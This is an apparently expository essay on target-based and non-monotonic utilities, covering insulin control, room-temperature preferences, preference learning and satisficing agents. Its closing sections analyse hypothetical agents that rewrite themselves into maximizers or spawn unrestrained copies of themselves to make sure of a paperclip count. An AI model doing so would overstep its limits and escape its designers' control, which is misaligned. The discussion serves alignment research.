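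Khamesian and colleagues' system recommends insulin injections and snacks to people who already use a pump. They built a separate simulator for each of 25 people from that person's own data, and assumed that everyone would follow every recommendation. Their best agent kept glucose in range 85.49% of the time on average, and with every trained agent, glucose was below range less than 1% of the time. But choosing actions at random kept it in range 61.75% of the time, so glucose seems fairly easy to control in these simulators. For four of the 25 people, even the best agent kept glucose in range less than 70% of the time.

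Other designers base the reward on how the body regulates itself, as researchers do with simulated animals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one such system, which its developers also tested on virtual patients.

### Whose target?

Each of these repairs requires the designer to know the target before training and the target to be the same for everyone who will use the result, and neither condition is guaranteed. Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022) note in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* that the recommended range in pregnancy is 63 to 140 mg/dL, because high glucose endangers the baby as well as the mother.

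Suppose three controllers hold glucose steady at 95, 120 and 150, and use 50, 46 and 42 units of insulin a day. If the objectives are minus the distance from 120 and minus the insulin used, the controllers' vectors are (−25, −50), (0, −46) and (−30, −42). The second dominates the first, so the designer discards the controller that holds glucose at 95, which a pregnant patient might have needed. Scoring glucose by its distance from 120 works for patients whose target is 120 but not for her, just as a fixed ideal speed would not suit some of the car's passengers.

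Ozaslan and colleagues adapted an existing glucose controller for pregnancy. It uses zone control, a form of model predictive control that applies no penalty while glucose is inside a zone and a growing penalty as glucose moves above or below it. They lowered the zone to 80–110 mg/dL by day and 80–100 mg/dL at night, and made the controller respond more strongly to high glucose and meals. In simulations of 10 adults under 13 scenarios, time in the pregnancy range rose from 70.6% to 80.8%. They report the new time below range as 3.5%, but subtracting their figures for time in range and above it from 100% gives 0.9%.

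The controller's zone is narrower than the range that matters to the patient, which leaves a margin for error. A target that works well in a controller therefore may not be the level the patient prefers.

For some groups of patients, more thresholds would help. If the designer records excess above 140 and excess above 180 as separate objectives, a pregnant patient can care about both, while another patient ignores the excess above 140. Neither patient's utility falls when either objective improves, so the weak form of monotonicity holds for both.

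This fails when one patient needs a blood sugar level that another must avoid. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a system to recommend insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. They report that its doses are in line with the recommended blood sugar range for critically ill patients, 140 to 180 mg/dL. A reading of 160 is on target for these patients but too high in pregnancy, so scoring "excess above 140" as always good or always bad would be wrong for one of the two groups.

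Scoring doctors by a system's reward can also be misleading, because they weren't trying to maximise it. Desman and colleagues trained their system on the records of 5,228 patients. They estimated that it would earn an average return of 0.0 on a separate test group, against −1.29 for the doctors who had treated those patients, but it has never been used to dose a patient. The system and the doctors disagreed most when blood sugar was around 140, the lower edge of the recommended range, where the doctors gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin and the system recommended 1.8. In blind ratings of 20 cases, senior intensive-care doctors judged the system's doses at least as safe and effective as those of experienced colleagues. These ratings are better evidence than the estimated returns because they don't rely on the reward.

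The designer can relax the requirement for a common target by making the target an input. Suppose a walking robot receives a commanded speed $c$, in metres per second, and its reward at each step is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-c)^2}{0.25}\right),$$

where $v$ is its actual speed. If the command is 1, the robot earns 1 for walking at that speed, 0.37 for walking at 0.5 or 1.5, and 0.02 for standing still. It would also earn only 0.02 a step if it lurched between 0 and 2, even though its average speed would be exactly right. Because the command is part of what the robot observes, a single policy can learn to follow many different speeds. The designer has to know the range of likely commands during training, but not which one a particular user will give.

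Some insulin systems already let users set their glucose target. Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, studied 8,604 users of an app whose default target is 105. Users can set any target from 80 to 198, and a different one for each half-hour of the day.

Someone still has to find the right setting for an adjustable target. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, insulin pump users spent three weeks with a target of 120 and then three with a target of 100. Time in range tended to rise at the lower target. Time below 70 didn't change in adults, but rose from 1.6% to 1.9% in participants aged 7 to 17. Everyone had the higher target first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the system.

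## Ratings of room temperature

A tenant who can't name her ideal temperature can say how much she liked a particular evening. Suppose she spends evenings at 14, 19, 22 and 30 °C, all at the same cost, and rates them 2, 7, 9 and 1 out of 10. A designer can fit a curve to these ratings to find out whether she prefers more warmth, less warmth or a temperature in between.

If the designer assumes that more warmth is never worse, the fitted curve can't fall, so the rating of 1 at 30 °C has to be averaged with the higher ratings before it. Averaging it with the 9 at 22 °C gives 5, which is still below the 7 at 19 °C, so all three are replaced by their mean, 17/3. The non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error is therefore 2, 5.67, 5.67, 5.67, which rates 30 °C as highly as 22 °C.

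### What the errors look like

The residuals, meaning the ratings minus the fitted values, show what has gone wrong. The table adds two other tenants for comparison.

| Tenant | Ratings at 14, 19, 22, 30 °C | Best increasing fit | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the cold | 9, 7, 2, 1 | 4.75, 4.75, 4.75, 4.75 | 4.25, 2.25, −2.75, −3.75 |
| Stops caring above 22 °C | 2, 7, 9, 8 | 2, 7, 8.5, 8.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
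| Likes 22 °C best | 2, 7, 9, 1 | 2, 5.67, 5.67, 5.67 | 0, 1.33, 3.33, −4.67 |

For the tenant who likes the cold, the objective has the wrong sign. The fit is flat, and reversing the sign makes it perfect. For the tenant who stops caring, the residuals are so small that her mood could explain them. For the tenant with a favourite temperature, the fit is good at the cold end, but after that the residuals are large and switch from positive to negative.

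Fitting both an increasing and a decreasing curve and keeping the better one doesn't work for her. The best decreasing curve gives ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 1, with a squared error of 26, compared with 34.7 for the best increasing curve. The designer would therefore conclude that she likes the cold and would rate 14 °C as highly as 22 °C.

All of this depends on one bad evening at 30 °C, when she may have had a fever. More ratings at 14 or 19 °C wouldn't show whether the curve keeps rising or rises and then falls, so the designer should ask her about 26 and 30 °C.

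### Learning from a ranking

Real evenings differ in more than temperature. Many people also find it easier to rank options than to score them, and the UTA methods (from the French *utilités additives*) work from rankings. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) credits the original method to Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos, who published it in 1982. A person first ranks a few options she knows well. A linear program, an optimization in which every formula is linear, then looks for a utility function that reproduces her ranking. The function can then score options she hasn't ranked.

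The utility of an option $a$ is a sum of curves, one for each criterion, and each curve $u_i$ consists of straight pieces between breakpoints $x_i^0, x_i^1, \dots$ The program also allows an error in each direction:

$$U'(a) = \sum_i u_i(a) + \sigma^{+}(a) - \sigma^{-}(a)$$

Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, set out the whole program, which is essentially

$$\begin{aligned}
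\text{minimize}\quad & \textstyle\sum_a \left(\sigma^{+}(a)+\sigma^{-}(a)\right) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & U'(a_k) \ge U'(a_{k+1}) + \varepsilon \quad \text{if she prefers } a_k \text{ to } a_{k+1}, \\
& U'(a_k) = U'(a_{k+1}) \quad \text{if she is indifferent}, \\
& u_i(x_i^{j+1}) - u_i(x_i^{j}) \ge 0, \\
& u_i(\text{worst}) = 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_i u_i(\text{best}) = 1.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and the errors can't be negative. The third constraint is monotonicity, which means that no piece of any curve may slope downwards. The last line fixes the scale, and it also relies on monotonicity because the designer has to know which end of each criterion is worst.

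The tenant ranks her evenings, from best to worst, as 22, 19, 14 and 30 °C. If temperature is the only criterion, the program has to give 14 °C a value of 0 and 30 °C a value of 1, although she prefers 14 °C. The total error is at least 1 + $\varepsilon$, which is more than the full range of the scale, so the designer will surely notice.

The fault is easier to miss with a second criterion. Suppose the program also includes cost, which was the same on all four evenings. It can give nearly all the weight to cost and almost none to temperature, which reduces the total error to 3$\varepsilon$, or 0.03 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The designer would conclude that the tenant hardly cares how warm the room is.

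Greco and colleagues list four options when the error can't reach zero. The designer can accept an imperfect function, divide the curves into more pieces, ask the person to revise her ranking, or search among functions with slightly larger errors. None of these options allows a curve to fall, so more pieces don't help this tenant. She also has no reason to revise her ranking, since she does dislike 30 °C.

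### Letting the curve turn

In Despotis and Zopounidis's version of the program, the curve for a criterion may not fall before a given breakpoint or rise after it. The program stays linear and fast, but the designer has to supply the peak. With a peak of 22 °C, the program reproduces the tenant's ranking without error, but with a peak of 19 °C an error remains, because she prefers 22 °C to 19 °C. A designer who doesn't know the peak could try every breakpoint, but five criteria with ten breakpoints each would require solving 100,000 programs.

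Kliegr's *UTA-NM* lets each piece of a curve slope up or down and adds a penalty to the total error each time the curve changes direction. The designer no longer has to specify the peak, but has to decide how much the error must fall to justify an extra change of direction. Counting these changes also requires yes-or-no variables, which make the program slow to solve.

Kliegr tested UTA-NM on an invented woman who ranks five possible partners by looks, wit and interest in sport, and who is supposed to like a moderate interest in sport best. A standard method that allows only increasing utility curves left a total error of 0.15, and Despotis and Zopounidis's method left 0.10, both in under a second. UTA-NM took 40 seconds and left no error, but it found no peak and made some of the curves decrease over their whole range.

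The reason is that the partners' sport scores, from first place to fifth, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "less sport is better" reproduces the ranking on its own. The ranking also contradicts the tastes Kliegr describes, because the woman puts Ashley second and Peter third, although Peter has better looks, more wit and exactly the moderate interest in sport that she is supposed to want. When Kliegr fixed the value of the lowest level of each trait at zero, UTA-NM did produce a curve with one turn. But five options are too few to tell whether she prefers a moderate interest in sport or simply less of it, and these five point to less.

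*A linear programming approach for learning non-monotonic additive value functions* (Ghaderi, Ruiz and Agell, 2017) keeps the program linear by balancing how sharply the model separates the options against how complex it is. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as restricting how much the slopes of the curves vary. Such a restriction discourages zigzags without counting them. It also discourages a curve that rises steeply and then goes flat, which a penalty on turns would not.

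### Sorting patients before surgery

Minoungou and colleagues' own method sorts options into ordered categories, such as patients who are more or less fit for surgery. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ and a set of approved values $A_i$. A patient goes into the better category if the weights of the criteria on which she has an approved value add up to a threshold:

$$\sum_{i:\,x_i \in A_i} w_i \ge \lambda$$

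The approved values are those above or below some limit, depending on whether more or less is better. For a single-peaked criterion, they form an interval, $\lvert x_i - m_i \rvert \le h_i$. As with blood sugar, closeness to a target replaces the raw reading, but here the algorithm learns the middle $m_i$ and the half-width $h_i$ from examples. It can also learn that only values outside an interval are good.

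They first tested the algorithm on random problems with 200 examples and four to nine criteria, where they knew the right answer. The learned models put about 93% of new cases in the right category, even though the algorithm often misidentified whether preference on a criterion was rising, falling, single-peaked or single-valleyed. With nine criteria, it was right 55% of the time when one shape was unknown and 35% when four were, compared with 25% for guessing.

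This is partly because some criteria barely affect the result. When one criterion's shape was unknown, the algorithm identified it 78% of the time if that criterion had at least twice the average weight, and 44% of the time if it had at most half the average. All these figures exclude runs that took more than an hour. With nine criteria and four unknown shapes, only 28% of runs finished in time.

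The researchers then used the records of 898 real patients, with eight medical indicators and doctors' ratings of their general health. They expected blood glucose to be single-peaked. The fitted model put 99.4% of these patients in the right category, but it treated lower glucose as better, with an upper limit of 118 mg/dL, so it would accept a reading of 50 mg/dL.

Glucose had a weight of only 0.03 in this model, but high glucose alone was enough to put a patient in the worse category, because the threshold was 0.98 and such a patient could reach at most 0.97.

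To get a peak, Minoungou and colleagues first removed 97 patients who had normal glucose but poor health, which didn't change the shape. They then removed another 177 who had glucose below 90 and good health. With the remaining 624, the algorithm found a peak, treated readings from 93 to 118 as acceptable, and classified every patient correctly. By then they had removed everyone in the two groups that didn't fit a peak, so the result shows that the algorithm can find a peak in clean data, not that the original data contained one.

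"Lower is better" may have been a fair description of those patients. The researchers count any reading below 90 as low, whereas the usual lower limit in diabetes care is 70, so many of the 177 may have been healthy. If the records contain few people with dangerously low glucose, no method can learn of the danger from them, and someone who already knows about it has to build that knowledge into the method.

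### What the constraint saves

Assuming monotonicity greatly reduces the data a designer needs. Ten temperatures can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways without ties. Of these rankings, 512 have a single peak, and one is increasing. A designer who knows that warmer is always better can therefore order the ten temperatures without any ratings.

The same is true with several criteria. Greco and colleagues propose a method that uses every increasing utility function that fits a person's comparisons. It treats one option as surely at least as good as another only if all these functions agree. Before the person has compared any options, the method gives the ranking by Pareto dominance, which Greco and colleagues call very poor because it leaves most pairs undecided.

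The constraint also protects against noise. Suppose a tenant who likes warmth rates 14, 19, 22, 26 and 30 °C at 2, 7, 6, 9 and 8. A curve through every rating has peaks at 19 and 26 °C and a dip between them, which is hard to believe. The best-fitting curve that never decreases has values of 2, 6.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 8.5, which removes both drops.

Kliegr gives a real example of the dilemma. Researchers asked transport managers at Belgian companies to rank freight services by cost, time, reliability and three other attributes, and increasing curves didn't fully reproduce any of the rankings the researchers reported. Some managers may have preferred a middle level of some attribute. Or they may have been inconsistent because they had too many services to rank, in which case curves that change direction would fit their mistakes. A more flexible model nearly always fits the same rankings better,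 so a better fit wouldn't show which explanation is right. The researchers would have to hold back some rankings and see which model predicts them better.

A designer who doubts monotonicity can still constrain utility, for example by assuming it has a single peak. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) assume that each office worker has one favourite temperature between 20 and 28 °C. They ask whether the person wants the room warmer, wants it cooler or is satisfied. They don't ask for comparisons between temperatures, because the room takes about half an hour to change and people forget how it felt before. "Warmer" means that utility is rising with temperature at the current setting, and "cooler" means that it is falling.

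If a person's preference has a single peak, one answer can rule out many temperatures. Someone who wants it cooler at 24 °C has a favourite below 24 °C, so the designer can ignore everything warmer. There are 17 temperatures at half-degree steps from 20 to 28 °C, and if the person answers consistently, repeatedly halving the range finds the favourite in at most five questions. Awalgaonkar and colleagues' system, which allows for mistaken answers, needed between 5 and 11. They contrast this with an earlier study that needed more than 90 votes, though the aim there was a full profile of a person's comfort, not only the peak.

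An answer of "satisfied" is the most direct evidence that someone has reached her favourite temperature, but it has no effect on the model's estimate. The model records "satisfied" as zero and multiplies the slope of the utility curve by this number, so by the paper's formula, the answer is equally likely whatever the slope.

Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, also collect judgements in stages, but for sorting problems with several criteria. Their method lets utility curves change direction while controlling the model's complexity, so a designer doesn't have to choose between strictly requiring monotonicity and imposing no constraint.

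### Stating the curve in advance

Experts may know enough to skip this kind of learning. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* has them specify an increasing, bounded utility curve for each objective before the search begins. This makes sense when evaluating each option takes substantial resources and the expert already thinks in terms of targets and limits. An option below a "hard bound" is unacceptable. Above a "soft bound", further improvement adds less utility, and beyond a saturation point it adds none.

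The main medical test was planning internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer. The objectives were a high dose to the tumour and low doses to the bladder, rectum and bowel. Since the doses to the organs account for much of the harm, it is reasonable for utility to increase with the tumour dose. The method returned plans with over 3% more utility than the next best method. Across all the tests, five options captured over 99% of the utility available in a much larger set.

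These scores use the same kind of bounded, increasing curves that guided the search. They show that the method serves the stated preferences well, but they can't show that a doctor's real preferences are increasing. The researchers acknowledge that some people will struggle to state bounds, and that badly chosen curves could make the method overlook good options.

The tenant could easily make this mistake. If she sets her hard bound at 16 °C, her soft bound at 20 °C and her saturation point at 22 °C, the resulting curve gives 30 °C the same rating as 22 °C, as the increasing fit did. After one evening at 30 °C, she would realize that she needs to add degrees above 22 °C as a separate objective to minimize.

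## A gathering agent that should stop at enough

The tenant's favourite temperature applies to every hour of the evening, but some targets apply to a total. Suppose a household needs ten bundles of firewood a week and sends a robot to gather them. The designer can't score each bundle by its closeness to a target, the way one can score a single blood sugar reading, because only the week's total can be too high or too low.

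Vamplew and colleagues consider agents that gather resources from the same place, where one that takes more than it needs may harm the others. They also cite a wider concern among AI safety researchers, that an agent intent on maximizing its reward can cause damage if the reward doesn't fully match what people want. They suggest a utility that falls once the agent has collected a satisfactory amount:

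$$u_\omega = -\left|\,\omega - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\,\right|$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\omega$ is the satisfactory total. They call such agents satisficing, meaning that the agents look for a result that is good enough. With a reward of one per bundle, $\omega = 10$ and no discounting, the robot does best by bringing home exactly ten bundles.

### A flatter slope still rewards taking more

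A designer might hope to get the same restraint from diminishing returns, where each bundle adds less utility than the one before. The table compares diminishing returns with a threshold and with the falling utility.

| Bundles, $x$ | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, $\ln(1+x)$ | 0 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| Threshold, $\min(x, 10)$ | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
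| Falling, $-\lvert 10-x \rvert$ | −10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −30 |

With diminishing returns, the eleventh bundle adds only 0.09, but if gathering more has no downside, the robot will take all 40 if it can, just as it would if every bundle were worth the same. Putting a ceiling on utility doesn't change this. The function $1 - e^{-x}$ never exceeds 1 and reaches 0.99995 at ten bundles, but it is still slightly higher at forty.

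Diminishing returns do limit gathering when something counts against it. If the effort of gathering each bundle subtracts 0.1 from the robot's utility, the robot stops at 9, because the tenth would add less than 0.1. If the effort subtracts only 0.01, it stops at 99. The stopping point therefore depends on how much effort each bundle takes, and a more efficient robot gathers more wood for a household whose needs haven't changed.

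A second objective has a similar effect. Suppose the robot also fetches water, each unit of wood or water takes an hour, and its utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. It gathers ten units of each in 20 hours and a hundred of each in 200 hours, so only the available time limits how much it gathers. Vamplew and colleagues describe earlier agents that shift their emphasis between objectives like this, either at a hard threshold or gradually. An agent with a single objective has no other objective to shift to, so they turn to a utility that falls.

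The threshold does better than diminishing returns, since the robot stops at exactly ten whether the penalty per bundle is 0.1 or 0.01. With no penalty, it is indifferent between 10 and 40, unless some of the wood may be useless. Suppose each bundle independently has a one-in-five chance of rotting, and only sound bundles count. Each extra bundle then makes it slightly more likely that at least ten will be sound, so the robot takes every bundle it can find. With the falling utility it takes 12, because a thirteenth is more likely to add to a surplus than to make up a shortfall.

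An eleventh bundle harms the neighbours, not the household. As with the alloys, the peak comes from a side effect that isn't itself an objective. If the designer made the neighbours' remaining wood a second objective, the robot could take fewer than ten bundles in a hard winter and more when nobody else wants any. With the falling utility alone, it takes ten in both cases. The falling utility is therefore a substitute for an objective the designer left out, and it makes most sense when nobody can measure that objective.

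### Ten on average, or ten every week

Suppose one policy brings home 0 or 20 bundles with equal probability, and another always brings home 9.

| Policy | Average total | Utility under SER | Utility under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Always 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 |

Under SER the gamble gets a perfect score, although the agent never brings home exactly ten bundles. Under ESR it scores far worse than the steady policy. SER is defensible if the household has a dry shed, because a surplus one week can then make up for a shortage the next. SER makes no sense for fresh fish, which spoils, or if taking 20 bundles in one week leaves the neighbours without heat.

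The two criteria also give different results for the other two shapes. With the threshold, the gamble scores 10 under SER and 5 under ESR, against 9 for the steady policy. One of the gamble's outcomes still gets the full score with the threshold, whereas with the falling utility both outcomes score −10 and only their average scores well.

A common way of training agents can apply SER by accident. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the average return that will follow each action. If it then applies a non-linear utility to those averages, it evaluates the gamble as though it produced ten bundles. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) call this value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on a choice between two actions with three objectives, where the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One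 action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), each worth 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), is worth only 5. The other always gives (8, −3, −3), worth 7. Under ESR, the agent should choose the first action. They ran 100 trials at each of many settings, and with learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended up choosing the second action in all but one trial.

They show that interference can happen even when the environment isn't random, because an agent may choose at random between actions it considers equally good. They say this can't happen with an ordinary single reward, since equally good actions must then have the same average reward. But it can happen with a single reward and a falling utility. Suppose one path leads to a clearing where the robot can take either 8 or 12 bundles, and another path always yields 9. Since 8 and 12 both score −2, the robot picks between them at random and learns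 that the clearing yields 10 on average. It then prefers the clearing, where it always scores −2, to the other path, where it would score −1.

Always breaking ties the same way would fix this example, because the robot would learn that the clearing yields 8. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues report that consistent tie-breaking reduces the problem in such environments but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the robot has to remember

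Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. Nonlinear utilities don't add up this way. If the robot collects six bundles and then four, the separate utilities are −4 and −6, which add up to −10, but the utility of all ten is 0.

The robot therefore needs a record of what it has collected, just as the submarine needed a clock, because a pile of four bundles is exactly right when the robot has six but useless when it already has ten.

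*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that if later rewards count for less, the record must also include the time. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot has a discounted total of 6, and it can take one last pile of either 5 or 10 bundles. At step 2 each bundle counts for 0.81, so the smaller pile brings the total to 10.05 and is the better choice. At step 10 each bundle counts for about 0.35, so the smaller pile would bring the total to 7.74 and the larger to 9.49, and the robot should take the larger.

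Discounting can also change how much wood counts as enough. If all the wood is ten steps away, ten bundles have a discounted total of about 3.5, and a robot with a discounted target of 10 would gather about 29 bundles. A household that needs ten actual bundles should leave discounting out of the formula.

Shaping rewards, which designers often add to help an agent learn, can cause similar trouble. A robot might get +1 for each step towards the trees and −1 for each step away. If every run starts three steps from the trees and ends among them, these rewards always add 3 to the total. This doesn't change the best policy for an agent that maximises total reward, but a robot with a target of 10 now does best to collect seven bundles. Vamplew and colleagues warn that shaping may change the best policy when the utility is non-linear, and suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

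### Can an ordinary reward do the same job?

Vamplew and colleagues say that a designer could also get an agent to stop by changing the reward. For example, each of the first ten bundles could earn +1 and each later one −1. The total reward is then $10 - \lvert 10 - x \rvert$, which ranks every count the same way as the falling utility. They prefer to keep the target in the utility function because a single training process can then learn policies for several targets, and people can see how the agent behaves under each target before choosing one.

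But the changed reward works only if the state includes the count, because otherwise the eleventh bundle must get the same reward as the tenth. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study what a designer can express with a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. They say a reward expresses a task only if it ranks *all* policies correctly, not just if it picks out the best one. They prove that such a reward can express preferences over the expected returns for several objectives only when those preferences amount to a weighted sum of the returns.

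The falling utility fails this test under SER. Suppose one policy always collects 0 bundles, another always collects 20, and a third has the same expected rewards as choosing between them by a fair coin toss. Under any ordinary reward, the third policy's expected reward is halfway between those of the other two, so it can't beat both. But the falling utility gives the third policy 0 and each of the others −10.

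The weights in the theorem can be negative, so an ordinary reward can represent an objective that has the wrong sign. It can't represent an expected total whose value should level off or fall beyond 10, if the robot can reach totals on both sides of 10. Skalse and Abate also show that, except in trivial cases, no reward can represent a rule that ranks policies by how many objectives reach a threshold.

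Their second theorem is about single runs. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no ordinary reward can turn a return into its logarithm, for example. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the falling utility under ESR, because that utility ranks runs differently from the original return. The eleventh-bundle case covers that utility more simply.

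There are two ways around these results. The first is to use an ordinary reward that makes the desired policy the best one, which is possible for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Skalse and Abate give this little weight because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. The second is to include the history in the state. Skalse and Abate object that a reward built for one environment requires detailed knowledge of it and may not work in another. This is a fair objection to recording everything that has happened, but a counter of bundles is easy to add and would work in any forest.

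### Exactly 100 paperclips

A peak in the utility function removes an agent's incentive to gather more of the resource past that peak, but some AI safety researchers doubt that it prevents extreme behavior.

Armstrong (2011) makes an early version of this objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He considers an agent that is content once it expects to have made nine paperclips. If the agent can rewrite itself, he argues, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to meet that goal, because a maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and so should do at least as well.

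Commenters on his post noticed that the agent's behavior depends on exactly how its utility is defined. An agent whose utility is $\min(\mathbb{E}[x], 9)$ would be content with a one in $10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. One whose utility is $\mathbb{E}[\min(x, 9)]$ would prefer nine certain paperclips. This is again the difference between SER and ESR. Another commenter suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. That agent would not want to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range.

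That answer works against a helper that maximizes paperclips, but not against one that maximizes the agent's own utility, since such a helper would be very good at hitting the target. With a falling utility under ESR, the helper always has something left to do, because the agent can never be quite sure that it has the right number of paperclips.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025) recommends agents that keep several quantities near their targets, and claims that such an agent will come to rest once it has reached them. A commenter objects with the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing else, but is slightly averse to effort. The AI wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it might rent a server and run a copy of itself without the aversion to effort. The copy would then work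 without limit to become more and more certain that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the count is off by one, each unit of effort put into checking halves that chance, and each unit of effort lowers utility by 0.001. The AI stops checking after eight units, when the chance of an error is about 0.002 and its utility, including the effort, is about −0.010. If it can instead use five units to build a helper that removes practically all the error, its utility is about −0.005, so it builds the helper. The designer removed the assumption that more paperclips are always better, but the AI's utility still always increases with the probability of having the right number.

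Pihlakas accepts that something like this could happen and says that a target is necessary for a safe design but not sufficient. He disputes that using the helper has no downside. He argues that the main agent is responsible for whatever the helper does, and that a well-designed helper would respect the main agent's other targets. He adds that effort spent on walls should have diminishing returns, so at some point other objectives should come first. He also questions the task itself, because people who order 100 paperclips usually intend to take them away, and nobody needs the bin to contain 100 forever.

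The point about responsibility helps only if the agent's utility includes that responsibility. If the AI loses 0.001 of utility for each unit of its helper's work, just as it does for its own, then commissioning endless checks would leave it worse off. But holding somebody liable afterwards doesn't change what the AI prefers. Diminishing returns are a weak defence, as they were with the robot, because even a tiny gain is worth having if the AI gives up nothing to get it. The commenter had also anticipated the appeal to other objectives, since an AI can pursue those while its helper builds the fortress. Other objectives restrain the helper only if its activities set them back, for instance by using electricity that the AI is supposed to save.

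Pihlakas's remark about taking the paperclips away is the strongest part of his reply. If the task is to hand over 100 paperclips by Friday, nothing that happens on Saturday can raise the AI's utility, so the AI has no reason to guard the bin for ever. A deadline limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the AI might still check the count over and over on Thursday, and it might be uncertain afterwards whether it had really handed them over.

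So the objection works against an agent that has one target and can build a helper without giving anything up, and Pihlakas's reply works to the extent that the designer gives the agent a different objective. Another commenter thinks designs like his suit agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves. That limit seems reasonable, because the helper argument assumes an agent that can build a helper easily.

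### Aiming for a range

If certainty is worth pursuing without limit because the agent still maximizes something, a designer could try to do without maximizing. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent a set of acceptable expected totals, which they call an aspiration set. The quantities needn't be ones that anybody wants more of. Their example is a request for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, at no more than €1 each:

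$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0;\; c \le o + a = 10\}$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples, and $c$ is the cost. Any policy whose expected totals fall inside the set fulfils the request, and the agent never combines the three quantities into one number. This in effect extends the commenter's suggested range of 8 to 11 paperclips to several quantities.

The agent first works out which expected totals it can still reach from each state and after each action. With one quantity, these totals form an interval. The agent then carries its aspiration forward step by step. Suppose the household would accept an expected 9 to 11 bundles, and the robot can send a large cart or a small one. Neither cart can meet the request alone, because the large one brings back an expected 12 to 20 bundles, depending on how full it is, and the small one brings back 0 to 8.

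The robot moves the interval up to 12 to 14, where it fits the large cart, and down to 6 to 8, where it fits the small one. If it sends each cart half the time, the average of the two intervals is 9 to 11, as required. It can also shrink the intervals, say to 12 to 13 and 7 to 8. The average then stays within the required range for any probability of sending the large cart between 40% and 60%, so aiming for narrower intervals later gives the robot more freedom now in how often it sends each cart.

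After sending a cart, the robot sets a new aspiration for each possible outcome in the same way. Suppose it sends the large cart with an aspiration of 12 to 14 bundles, and the road is equally likely to be dry or muddy. The cart can bring back 16 to 24 bundles on a dry road and 8 to 16 on a muddy road. The robot then aims for 16 to 18 if the road is dry and 8 to 10 if it is muddy, which again averages 12 to 14.

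With several quantities, the intervals become many-sided shapes that are hard to compute exactly. Dima and colleagues replace each shape with a simpler one inside it. They find its corners using a set of reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. If these policies are well chosen, the method is guaranteed to fulfil any achievable aspiration.

The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, a household with a dry road gets 16 to 18 bundles, and this counts as a success because other weeks make up for it. If the carts deliver exactly what the robot plans, a robot that maximized the falling utility under ESR would always send the small cart, filled to bring back 8, for a score of −2. The aspiring robot aims for the middle of each interval, so it brings back 7, 9 or 17 and its score averages −3.5. Dima and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest preferring actions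 that keep the variance low, but the guarantee doesn't include this preference.

Their agents differ from satisficers and quantilizers, which also avoid maximizing. A satisficer aims for an expected total of at least some amount, so its aspiration range extends up to the maximum. In their method, that range may later shrink and end below the highest total the agent could reach, so a satisficer can turn into an agent that aims for a middle range. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected return and picks at random from the top few per cent, so it still favours higher returns.

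An agent with an aspiration has no reason to build a fortress around its paperclips, because extra certainty doesn't count once the expected number is in the range. But a policy that includes a fortress is equally acceptable if it yields the right expected number, so avoiding such policies depends on how the agent chooses among the acceptable ones. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding actions that would give the agent the power to make the future very unpredictable, or that differ greatly from how people usually do the task. They advise against optimizing these criteria fully, since that would bring back the original problem. They suggest that the agent choose partly at random instead, on the grounds that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

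This is plausible when most of the available actions are harmless, as for a robot with two carts. It is less reassuring for an agent that can write and run programs, because an ordinary-looking action may start a process that does maximize something. The method also needs a complete model of a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, although preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that agents could learn the necessary values instead. If the model lists the small cart's capacity as 8 bundles when it is really 15, the robot will overshoot while still calculating an average of ten.

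## Simulated animals that must neither starve nor overeat

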